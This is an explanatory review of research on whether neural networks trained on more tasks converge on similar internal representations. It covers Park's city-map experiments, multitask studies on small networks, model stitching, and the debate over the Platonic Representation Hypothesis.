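The second half of the study tests whether the network trained on all seven tasks can add to its map. Park invented 100 cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic Ocean. Park then trained the network further, or *fine-tuned* it, on 100,000 questions from one task, each involving at least one Atlantis city. The data also included 20,000 of the original questions so that the network wouldn't forget the old cities, and a few hundred questions without Atlantis from every task to keep all seven in use.

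If the network relies on one map for everything, learning Atlantis's location from one task should help with all the others. After learning the new cities' angles, for example, it should also be able to give their compass directions. Park scored this on a scale from 0, for no improvement over the network before fine-tuning, to 1, for doing as well on Atlantis as on ordinary cities. The scale is logarithmic for numerical answers, so if fine-tuning cuts the error on Atlantis from 1,000 to 100, and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the network scores 0.5.

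How well the new knowledge carried over depended heavily on the task used for fine-tuning. It also correlated, though noisily, with the CKA scores from the first half of the study. Park calls a task *divergent* if networks trained on it alone have low CKA with those trained on other tasks, and knowledge learned through divergent tasks tended to carry over poorly. This is surprising, because the CKA scores came from separate networks that each learned one task from scratch, while the fine-tuned network had learned all seven together. Park suggests that certain combinations of task and architecture may lead gradient descent to bypass a shared representation.

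The clearest effects appeared when Park fine-tuned on two tasks at once. Across all 21 pairs of tasks, averaged over four seeds, the pairs that clearly did worse than expected all included distance, and adding the distance questions was worse than leaving them out. The questions for the two tasks don't contradict each other, so the network might be expected to score as well on any task as it would after fine-tuning on whichever of the two helps more. For example, if angle alone brought the score on some task to 0.7 and distance alone brought it to 0.2, the pair should reach about 0.7.

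Park trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and then used it to locate the new Atlantis cities. After fine-tuning on angle and compass, the probe placed them fairly close to their true positions. After fine-tuning on distance and perimeter, it failed completely. Errors were generally nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning tasks included distance, because the network had stored the new cities in directions that the probe did not capture.

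When Park trained a network with Atlantis included from the start, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so being an isolated group in the ocean doesn't seem to make them hard to represent. Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause either, since networks twice as wide, with about four times as many parameters, had the same trouble with distance.

The versions of the study differ on what divergent tasks harm. A second workshop paper, *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning* (2026), concludes that they actively harm performance on other tasks, while the ICML abstract claims only that they harm the integration of new cities into the representation. The narrower claim is easier to defend as a general statement, because almost all the evidence about "divergent tasks" comes from one task, distance. Crossing had even lower CKA scores when trained alone,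 but only because the model had not learned it. With one clear case, it is difficult to tell whether divergence itself predicts harm or whether distance questions are unusual in some other way. Park describes the evidence as correlational and doesn't claim that raising a task's CKA would make it a better task to fine-tune on.

### One map or several?

Park's explanation is that divergent tasks use *hidden spaces*, parts of the representation that neither the principal components nor the probes bring out. The trained network may compute its answers about ordinary cities from one shared map, while gradient descent on distance questions changes something else. In Park's terms, a network can be well organised in the forward pass, when it computes an answer, but not in the backward pass, when training works out how to change the weights.

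A simpler possibility is that the seven-task network already had a second source of distance information before fine-tuning. Its solution would then be redundant, with one large map for most tasks and a smaller representation that it used to compute distances. Fine-tuning on distance would put Atlantis in the smaller one because the network already relied on it for that task. Removing the large map's directions from the network's activations before fine-tuning could distinguish the two explanations. Its distance answers for ordinary cities should collapse if the first explanation is right and partly survive if the second is.

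High CKA scores can't rule out a hidden space with little variance, because such a space would barely affect them, like the weak feature in the world with four states. Networks with different tasks therefore converge in the parts of their representations with the most variance, but smaller parts could still differ between networks and matter for some answers.

The Atlantis result also shows a practical limit of convergence, because the agreement that several tasks had produced for 5,075 cities did not extend to the hundred new ones. Two copies of the same seven-task network start with identical representations, but if one learns about Atlantis from angles and compass directions and the other from distances and perimeters, they end up representing the new cities in quite different places.

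## Do other controlled multitask experiments agree?

Like Park's, other controlled experiments show that learning more tasks changes a network's representation, but they offer much weaker evidence that separately trained networks become alike. Most examine one network at a time, and those that compare networks keep the number of tasks per network constant.

### Integers and permutations

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* most closely resembles the city study. Meng and colleagues trained small models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about either whole numbers or permutations, which are orderings of a list. The whole-number tasks include addition, finding greatest common divisors and reversing a number's digits. The permutation tasks ask for properties of an ordering of 2 to 30 items, such as how many items are in their original places. Each set of tasks contains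 all the smaller sets, and the models have a fixed size, so the design meets two conditions of the intersection argument.

Meng and colleagues tested whether more tasks produced richer representations by training linear probes to predict quantities from tasks a model had never learned. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In transformers trained on integers, the score rose steadily from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simpler type of network, showed no such trend.

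For permutations, the transformers' score rose from 0.207 after training on one property to 0.308 after training on eight, then fell to 0.301 with sixteen. Untrained transformers scored 0.215, because a random network also mixes its inputs in ways that a linear readout can use. Training on one property therefore made the others no easier to read than no training did, and training on eight raised the score less than 0.1 above the untrained score.

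These scores are also weak evidence about whether the models are alike. A probe with an R² of 0.3 leaves 70% of the variation in the property unexplained, and the unexplained part may differ between two models with the same score.

### More tasks, less practice

Adding tasks means either training for longer or training less on each task. Meng and colleagues kept the length of training constant at 20,000 batches of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples. A 16-task model therefore trains on about 80,000 examples of each task, compared with all 1.28 million for a one-task model. If they had kept the number of examples per task constant instead, the 16-task model would have trained 16 times as long, and any difference between the models might have come from the extra training.

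The lack of practice hurt performance. The integer transformers' accuracy at addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. The Anna Karenina argument is about competent models, so this experiment can't tell us what sixteen well-learned tasks would do to a representation. (Park faced the same trade-off, but even the seven-task network saw millions of rows for each task.)

Which tasks a model had learned could matter more than how many. Meng and colleagues gave the integer transformers 20 examples of a new task, subtracting 1 from a number. The eight-task model reached 72% accuracy and the four-task model only 0.3%. The eight tasks included adding 1, and without that task the model's accuracy fell to 17%. The 16-task model had also learned to add 1, but it reached just 21%. Doubling its training gave it as much practice per task as the eight-task model but raised its accuracy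 only to 36%, so lack of practice explains just part of the gap.

### Models of related properties

Meng and colleagues also measured CKA between separately trained permutation models. They trained 48 models, one for each combination of 16 properties and three random seeds. The properties formed eight mathematically related pairs, such as *descents*, the places where an item is followed by a smaller one, and *recoils*, the descents of the inverse permutation. The ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents. Its inverse, which lists the positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, is 2, 4, 1, 3. The inverse has one descent, so the original ordering has one recoil.

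Pairs of models for related properties had an average CKA of 0.1375, compared with 0.0903 for other pairs. When Meng and colleagues shuffled the property labels, a difference at least this large appeared only 1.5% of the time. The relation between two properties therefore seems to affect how similar their models are, but both averages are low.

For all eight pairs, CKA was higher when the researchers transformed one model's input to match the relation than when they used the wrong transformation or none. For example, the recoils model received the inverse of the ordering given to the descents model. However, the matching transformation also makes the two correct answers equal, or in one pair different by exactly 1. The test therefore resembles comparing two models that do the same task with differently presented inputs, so some increase in CKA is expected.

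In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues compared pairs of models that each learned four properties and shared none. They varied how many of one model's properties had a related property in the other.

| Related pairs between the two models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2935 |
| 1 | 0.2752 |
| 2 | 0.2662 |
| 4 | 0.3648 |

Average CKA is highest with four related pairs, but the results varied so much that this could easily be chance. CKA rose at every step in only one of the twelve combinations of task sets and seeds, and in five it was no higher with four related pairs than with none.

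The four-property models scored about 0.27 to 0.36 and the one-property models about 0.09 to 0.14, which would fit Park's finding that networks become more alike as they learn more tasks. But Meng and colleagues did not design the two experiments to be compared, so the difference could come from the choice of properties or other details, and it is at most a reason to run a proper test.

Their main permutation experiment already contains suitable models, although the published CKA scores come from others. In each repetition, the researchers divided 32 properties into two groups of 16 and trained one series of models on each group, so at every level from 1 to 16 tasks there are two models with no task in common. Measuring CKA between them would extend Park's comparison well beyond three tasks per network, though the lack of practice would still complicate the result.

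### Untangling the hidden variables

Several studies examine how learning many tasks affects the form of a representation. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that training on several tasks through shared layers seems to encourage *disentangled* representations, which encode each factor behind the data separately. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied the effect of multitask training in feedforward networks, where information flows only from input to output.

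Each input depended on five hidden variables. Another network scrambled these variables into a pattern with almost 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. The main network received this pattern and learned multiple yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of hidden variables in two with a random flat boundary, and the network had to tell which side an input was on.

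Johnston and Fusi call a representation *abstract* if a readout trained in one region also works in another. For example, if colour and shape vary along separate directions, a readout that can tell red from blue berries of one shape will work for every shape. They trained linear readouts on half of the space and tested them on the other half. With five variables, the readouts' accuracy on new yes-or-no questions passed 90% once the network had learned eight tasks. Readouts that estimated the variables' actual values passed an r² of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, once it had learned nine.

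A linear readout could already solve the tasks from the scrambled input pattern, so the network could have kept that pattern and still performed well. Tangled representations were therefore in the solution set, but training moved the network away from them.

Johnston and Fusi attribute this to how networks learn from their errors. Training strengthens the part of the representation that varies along with the correct answers. The answers to P such tasks about D variables have roughly as many dimensions as the smaller of P and D, so with five variables, even fifty tasks mostly strengthen the same five dimensions. This resembles the explanation suggested for Park's networks, where further tasks made an existing map larger relative to everything else.

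The result depends on the kind of task. Johnston and Fusi also used *grid tasks*, which divide the space into chambers and assign each chamber a yes or a no at random. The answers to one grid task are almost useless for predicting the answers to another, so each new task adds roughly one new dimension instead of strengthening the old ones. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop strongly abstract representations of the five variables. Networks that also learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries kept strongly abstract representations even with more than 45 grid tasks.

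Grid tasks could still make networks alike in another way. The simplest grid cuts each of the five variables in two, giving 32 chambers. If a linear readout had to be able to make every possible yes-or-no division of these chambers, the network would have to place them at the corners of a 31-dimensional version of the tetrahedron from the four-state world. A linear map could then turn one such network's layout into another's, but the layouts might not preserve which chambers are neighbours in the original space. Learning many tasks may therefore make representations of the world more alike without making them more accurate.

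Johnston and Fusi trained ten networks for each number of tasks but tested each one against the true variables rather than the other networks. The networks' high scores imply that they share some linearly readable features, but not necessarily a geometry.

### Why noise helps

The theorem in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* requires tasks with flat boundaries that together span the space of hidden variables, so there must be at least as many tasks as variables. The network must also give the correct probability for every answer, and its observations must be noisy.

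Noise is necessary because it makes probabilities carry information about distance. Suppose the network has seen t noisy measurements of the hidden variables, and their average lies at a distance d from a task's boundary. If σ is the size of the noise, the correct probability that the true point lies on the same side is approximately

p = Φ(d√t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. With one measurement and σ = 0.2, a point 0.1 from the boundary gives a probability of 0.69, and a point 0.2 away gives 0.84. One can therefore work backwards from the probability to the distance. Without noise, both probabilities would be 1, and the answer would reveal only the side. Once the distances to enough boundaries are known, simple algebra gives the point's position.

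The guarantee depends on exact probabilities, not just correct answers, as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. If the readout uses an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, a linear function can also approximately recover the estimated position.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel experimented with recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers. In the tests with two variables, they trained linear probes on three quarters of the space and tested them on the remaining quarter. The median r² in recurrent networks was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for probes trained and tested on the whole space. A recurrent network trained without noise did not form the continuous two-dimensional sheet of memories that the others had.

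Networks trained on about three tasks with strong noise could generalise as well as networks trained on about twelve with less noise, although their accuracy during training was lower. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how tightly training constrains a representation, because it ignores how much information each answer provides.

Transformers needed fewer tasks than recurrent networks. With as many tasks as variables, the transformers generalised almost perfectly, and their directions for different variables were already nearly at right angles. The recurrent networks needed many more tasks than variables before the angles approached 90 degrees. The team trained five networks for each setting but, like Johnston and Fusi, did not compare them with one another.

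### Forcing units to match

These experiments concern whether the hidden variables can be read out linearly, but a linear representation can still mix the variables across its units. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) changes the architecture to prevent this. The last layer before the readout is divided into groups of units, and only the unit with the largest input in each group switches on. The hidden variables are categories, such as shape or colour, instead of positions on a scale.

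They proved that if such a network predicts the correct probabilities for a sufficiently varied set of linear tasks, each group must represent exactly one variable and each unit exactly one category. Only the order of the groups and of the units within them can vary. The proof assumes that the groups have the same structure as the variables, such as five groups of five units for five variables with five categories each.

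In this matched setting, Gutheil and colleagues trained five networks on 30 tasks. Three solved the tasks perfectly, and all three recovered the variables. The researchers checked each network only against the true categories, but their results imply that the three networks' representations differ only in the order of the units. Any two of them therefore have a CKA of 1, and would also pass a test that requires individual units to match.

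The theory requires at least 25 tasks here, one for each category. Training on 20 tasks still recovered the variables in three of five runs, but no run with 15 or fewer tasks solved them perfectly. So the tasks were harder to learn when there were fewer of them, much as Park's networks could learn the crossing task only alongside another task.

The match became looser when Gutheil and colleagues gave each group more units than its variable needed. They used 50 tasks, variables with three to nine categories, and ten units per group. Four of the five networks solved the tasks perfectly, and in those four, every category had its own set of units. In the fifth, the extra units in a group representing a three-category variable carried information about a different variable.

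The method also worked with pictures of coloured shapes. Three of five networks recovered shape, colour and both coordinates exactly, and the other two recovered 26 and 28 of the 29 categories. The researchers penalised large readout weights here because the match was weaker without the penalty. Varied tasks, accurate probabilities and an architecture that allows few other representations together produce the close match in these networks.

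### One task, several algorithms

The multitask scaling hypothesis predicts the most variety among models trained on a single task, so single-task experiments provide a baseline. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 numbers. They found that networks with perfect accuracy used quite different methods.

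On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles to get 390 degrees, equivalent to 30 degrees, the position of 1. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. The averages of 0 and 1, and of 5 and 8, lie on the same line because those pairs also add up to 1 modulo 12, so the line identifies the sum.

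The Pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three circles together.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. The Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input against each other. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers can compute. When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, the learned algorithm changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. The change required stronger attention in wider networks.

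Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others placed them along lines or three-dimensional curves. Under the Anna Karenina argument, we would expect this variety from a single narrow task, but the results don't show whether more tasks would reduce it. Training the same networks on several operations modulo 59 and counting the algorithms again would test that.

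*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of MLPs are versions of one algorithm. The paper relates this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

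A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to supply exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues find that the networks use an approximate version. Each unit follows a wave of some frequency around the circle of numbers and responds to a set of answers that includes the correct one. Units with other frequencies respond to different sets, and adding up their votes singles out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough, and they find about that many in Clocks, Pizzas and most MLPs. (MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency.)

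The two papers are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. Networks that share an algorithm at this level can still have quite different representations. The algorithm begins by choosing frequencies at random, and nothing in the task favors one choice over another.

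Suppose one network puts the numbers 0 to 58 on a circle with frequency 3, so that counting through them goes around the circle three times, and another network uses frequency 17. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all 59 numbers, so every dot product in the numerator of CKA is zero, which makes the CKA between the two sets of number vectors zero. No linear map turns one set into the other either. The two networks would still have the same accuracy and use the same abstract algorithm.

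### Shared dynamics without shared geometry

A similar split appears in recurrent networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, weight penalty and random seed. Their representational geometry clustered by both activation function and architecture.

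The researchers compared how the networks computed by looking at their fixed points, as Driscoll and colleagues later did in their study of shared motifs. One task had three inputs that occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to remember the latest pulse on each. There are eight possible combinations, and a typical network had eight stable fixed points near the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them steered the activity from one memory to another.

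The researchers reduced each network to a graph of its fixed points, with the probability that a small push would move the network from one to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures, even though the exact shapes of the cubes differed. The agreement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up fewer than 10% of the total. In another task, which required adding up one noisy signal while ignoring a second, the arrangement of fixed points still clustered by activation function.

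Much of the shared structure follows from what the tasks require. A network that must hold any of eight combinations for an unknown time needs eight stable states, but the task does little to constrain how they are spaced.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that geometric similarity scores can be high for reasons unrelated to competence. They measured similarity with a form of canonical correlation that first drops the weakest directions. On the task with noisy signals, trained tanh networks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained ReLU networks.

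The activation function also affects how networks divide tasks among their units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), networks with softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU) and networks with tanh units each learned 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. For one pair of tasks, 74% of the softplus units specialised in one or the other, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

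| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Did they compare separate models? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, main experiment | Number of tasks, from 1 to 16 | Linear probes for unlearned properties | No | Scores generally rose in transformers, but not in MLPs |
| Same, one property per model | Whether the two models' properties were related | CKA | Yes | 0.1375 for related properties, 0.0903 for others |
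| Same, four properties per model | Number of related pairs | CKA | Yes | No consistent rise |
| Johnston and Fusi | Number and kind of tasks | Whether readouts work in new regions | No | They do after 8 or 9 tasks with flat boundaries, but not reliably after grid tasks alone |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Tasks, variables, noise and architecture | Whether probes work in new regions | No | They do once there are enough tasks, with noise; transformers need fewer |
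| Gutheil and colleagues | Number of tasks and units per group | Match between units and true categories | No, only with the true categories | Units matched categories in networks that solved the artificial tasks perfectly |
| Zhong and colleagues | Attention, width and depth, with one task | Algorithm used | Yes | Several algorithms, all accurate |
| McCracken and colleagues | Architecture, depth and modulus, with one task | Frequencies and responses of units | Yes | One abstract algorithm |
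| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Architecture, activation function, size and weight penalty, with one task per network | Geometry and fixed points | Yes | Different geometry, mostly similar fixed points |

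## Are models that can do more tasks more alike?

Among 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Most other evidence from large trained models concerns accuracy, size or skill at predicting text, not the number of tasks a model can do. Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured similarity is real. The large models differ in many ways at once, unlike the small networks in the controlled experiments, because nobody built them to test the Anna Karenina argument.

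### Stitching trained networks together

Much of the early evidence comes from the stitching experiments of Bansal and colleagues, who joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. They began with pairs of image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random starting weights, all trained to sort the small pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The architectures included convolutional networks of several widths and depths and a vision transformer. The combined network's error rate was at most about three percentage points above the original's, wherever they made the join. The result was similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of pictures.

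The training method made little difference either. Supervised networks learn from labelled pictures, while self-supervised networks learn their features from unlabelled ones and use labels only to train a simple classifier on top. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the early layers of self-supervised networks worked inside a supervised one with a penalty of up to five points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the stitching penalty never went above three points, although CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers.

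An experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes close to testing the effect of task breadth. They trained a network only to tell animals from objects such as ships and trucks, then stitched its early layers into a network trained to distinguish all ten classes. The first half of its layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own. Early layers from networks trained on labels that were 10% or 50% random also worked as well. Only those from a network trained on completely random labels did worse.

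Telling two groups apart rules out far fewer representations than telling ten classes apart, so the tasks alone would have allowed the two-class network to have quite different early layers. Its early layers still fitted, which suggests that the pictures and the training method shape early layers more than the labels do. The labels mattered more for later layers.

The experiments also support the idea that better networks have better versions of the same representation. A network trained on 10,000 pictures became more accurate when it received early layers from one trained on 25,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round.

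### Stitches between networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even between networks that rely on entirely different information. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own background colour, such as red for zeros and green for ones, so a network could classify the pictures by shape or by colour. They trained some networks to use only shape, by giving the digits random background colours, and others to use only colour, by showing them plain patches of colour with no digits.

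They then joined the early layers of a colour network to the late layers of a shape network, and trained the joining layer on the pictures in which colour and digit matched. The combined network was more accurate than the shape network on its own.

Some information about shape might still have leaked through the colour layers, so Smith and colleagues trained and tested the joining layer on plain patches of colour. They took the late layers from a network that had learned grey digits and scored 99.0% on that task. The combined network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy. Even random noise worked in place of the early layers, as long as it fell into ten clusters. They also report successful stitches between a network that recognises birdsong and one trained on ImageNet.

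Such stitches can succeed because the joining layer learns from the correct answers. If the early layers put each class in its own tight cluster, the joining layer only has to move each cluster to where the late layers classify it correctly. A linear map can do this because it can send ten linearly independent vectors to any ten targets. It can therefore send the cluster for red to activity that the late layers classify as a zero, even if the early layers represent nothing about the shape of a zero.

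Bansal and colleagues' check with an untrained network does not rule out that the joining layer just moves whole clusters, because an untrained network probably doesn't sort its inputs into clean clusters by class. A successful stitch therefore shows that the early layers separate the classes in a usable way, but not that they use the same features as the layers they replace. This objection is weaker for the earliest layers of networks that classify photographs. Those layers don't yet separate the classes well, so moving whole clusters would not be enough. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a joining layer that works.

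### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues tested breadth more directly, using 78 vision models and the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which cover natural photographs, specialised images and structured scenes. For each task, they trained a linear probe on each model with at most 10,000 examples, and counted the task as solved if the probe did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. They divided the models into five groups by the share of tasks solved and measured mutual nearest-neighbour alignment within each group, using 1,000 pictures from Places-365, a scene dataset separate from the benchmark.

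Models that solved more tasks tended to be more aligned with one another, while weak models varied more. Because the probes are linear readouts, "solving" a task here means much the same as supporting it, so this result is close to what the argument predicts. But the choice of measure may matter. Most of the measures Huh and colleagues tried gave closely correlated results across these models, but the trend they first saw with CKA was weak even among models trained on the same kind of data.

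The grouping also differs from the argument's comparison, which is between models that can do a short list of tasks and models that can do a longer list containing it. Strong models can do both lists, but Huh and colleagues' weak groups exclude them. Two weak models might also solve three tasks each and have none in common. A closer test would start with every model that solves one easy task, including the strong ones, then add tasks and check whether the models that solve all of them are more alike as the list grows. The same 78 models would be enough for this test.

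Even that test couldn't isolate the effect of breadth, because capable models also tend to be larger and to be trained on overlapping data with similar methods. In this collection, 49 of the 78 models were small networks, each trained on a different dataset, and many of those datasets consisted of synthetic images. Another 17 were vision transformers, some of them very large. The transformers probably make up most of the top group, so their alignment could come from their shared design or from the kind of photographs they were trained on. Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis predicts that size alone increases alignment, and they accept that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may push models toward similar designs.

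Models with a narrow task can be alike too. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently developed models of the forces between atoms organise atomic environments in very similar ways, despite differences in design and data. These models have essentially one task, so the number of tasks cannot explain their similarity unless each arrangement of atoms counts as a separate task, much as Huh and colleagues count each training example as a constraint.

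### Pictures and captions

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that models trained on the same data might become alike only because they all pick up its quirks. Agreement between a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text is harder to explain away.

Huh and colleagues tested for such agreement between vision models and three families of language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more it aligned with the vision models. The relationship was roughly linear, and the alignment score reached 0.16 for DINOv2, a family of self-supervised vision models. CLIP models, which are trained on pictures with captions, scored higher, but their alignment fell after further training on ImageNet classification. The drop would fit the idea that a narrower task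 leaves a model more freedom, but the further training also removed the captions.

Huh and colleagues' mathematical account of why pictures and text might agree does not depend on the number of tasks. It begins with a world made of separate events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of two events a and b measures how strongly they go together:

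PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two events each have a probability of 10% and occur together with a probability of 5%, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. If they occur together only as often as they would by chance, their PMI is zero.

Some *contrastive* models are trained to predict whether two observations occurred close together. Huh and colleagues show that in the ideal model, the dot product of two observations' representations equals the observations' PMI plus a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so the ideal picture model and the ideal text model have the same kernel apart from the constant.

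They illustrate the idea with colours. They worked out a layout of the colours from how often pixels of different colours occur near each other in photographs. This layout roughly matched the ones they obtained from two language models, and the way people perceive differences between colours.

Pictures and captions do not match one to one, since a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore expect a cap on alignment that depends on how much information the two inputs share and on the capacity of the models. They do not know whether this cap matters in practice. They also do not explain the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score, but part of it may come from what captions leave out, since more detailed captions raised alignment in a preliminary test.

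### Correcting for width and depth

Some of the rise in similarity with model size would appear even if the models had nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that wide layers get a higher CKA by chance. For two tables of independent random numbers with n rows, and with d₁ and d₂ columns, a short calculation gives a CKA of about

√[d₁ / (n + d₁)] × √[d₂ / (n + d₂)]

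With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in each layer, the chance level is 0.50. It rises to 0.67 if one layer has 8,192 units instead. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower. Nearest-neighbour alignment largely avoids the problem because its chance level does not depend on layer width.

Depth matters because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives a search for the best pair more chances of finding a high score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

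To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to estimate the score that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. They subtracted this threshold from the real score and rescaled the result so that a perfect match still scored 1. A raw CKA of 0.70 becomes 0.40 if the threshold is 0.50, but only 0.09 if the threshold is 0.67.

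They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour alignment stayed near 0.85. If Shi and colleagues are right that the correction can remove real agreement, the remaining trend in CKA may be an underestimate.

More capable models agreed increasingly on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between items, even short ones. Gröger and colleagues describe their conclusion as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Shi and colleagues say more bluntly that the hypothesis requires agreement on the strictest test, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weaker tests.

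### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree because there is no better candidate. If there are few pictures of cars, for example, both models may pick the same one. With millions of items, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

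Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions but looked for their neighbours among as many as 15 million items. Between DINOv2 and a language model, the alignment for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the examples they looked at, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates they had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement is still possible with the larger set.

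When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% of items as neighbours, instead of a fixed number, the alignment between vision and language stayed stable as the set grew. Among a million items, the trend with language ability disappeared for ten neighbours but returned for the closest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so they conclude that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is really agreement about broad categories.

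The drop might also have come from missing information, since a language model can't represent a car's pose if the caption doesn't mention it. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. The CKA between vision and language models then reached 83% to 92% of the level for pairs of vision models. A stricter measure, the rank correlation between the two models' distances for all pairs of items, reached only 51% to 58% of the level for pairs of vision models. Most of the agreement was in a few strong directions. Using only each model's three strongest directions, the rank correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

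Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that vision and language models share categories but arrange the items within them differently. But one of their results fits this poorly. Within single ImageNet classes, the rank correlation was 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, much closer than for all pairs of items. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how individual pictures relate to pictures in other classes.

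Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models that included recent ones. They focused on models that beat the strongest one in the original study on at least one benchmark. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted these models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average would. The line still had some predictive value on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Overall, alignment seemed to level off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they used. Comparisons like this require a model's activations, so outsiders can make them only for models whose developers release the weights.

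It isn't clear why. The vision model or the captions may limit the score, and Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when the vision and language models improve together. As with Park's networks, levelling off alone would not contradict the multitask scaling hypothesis.

### Where the two sides stand

Phillip Isola, the senior author of the platonic hypothesis paper, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". He thinks science should look for universals, and that what models have in common explains more than their differences. On this view, any alignment between models trained on such different data matters more than the cases where they fail to align.

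Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave* and advised three of the original paper's four authors, finds the differences between models more revealing. He objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what people encounter is hard to translate. *Back into Plato's Cave* compares vision and language models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world that each species lives in. These worlds can overlap without being identical. On this view, a high similarity score between a vision model and a language model would show how well one model's representations can be translated into the other's, not that the two are converging on the same representation.

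Others doubt that the scores can support such a general claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* needs a stronger account of what makes a representation about something, and warns that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the skull study, told Quanta Magazine that simple explanations won't work for systems with a trillion parameters.

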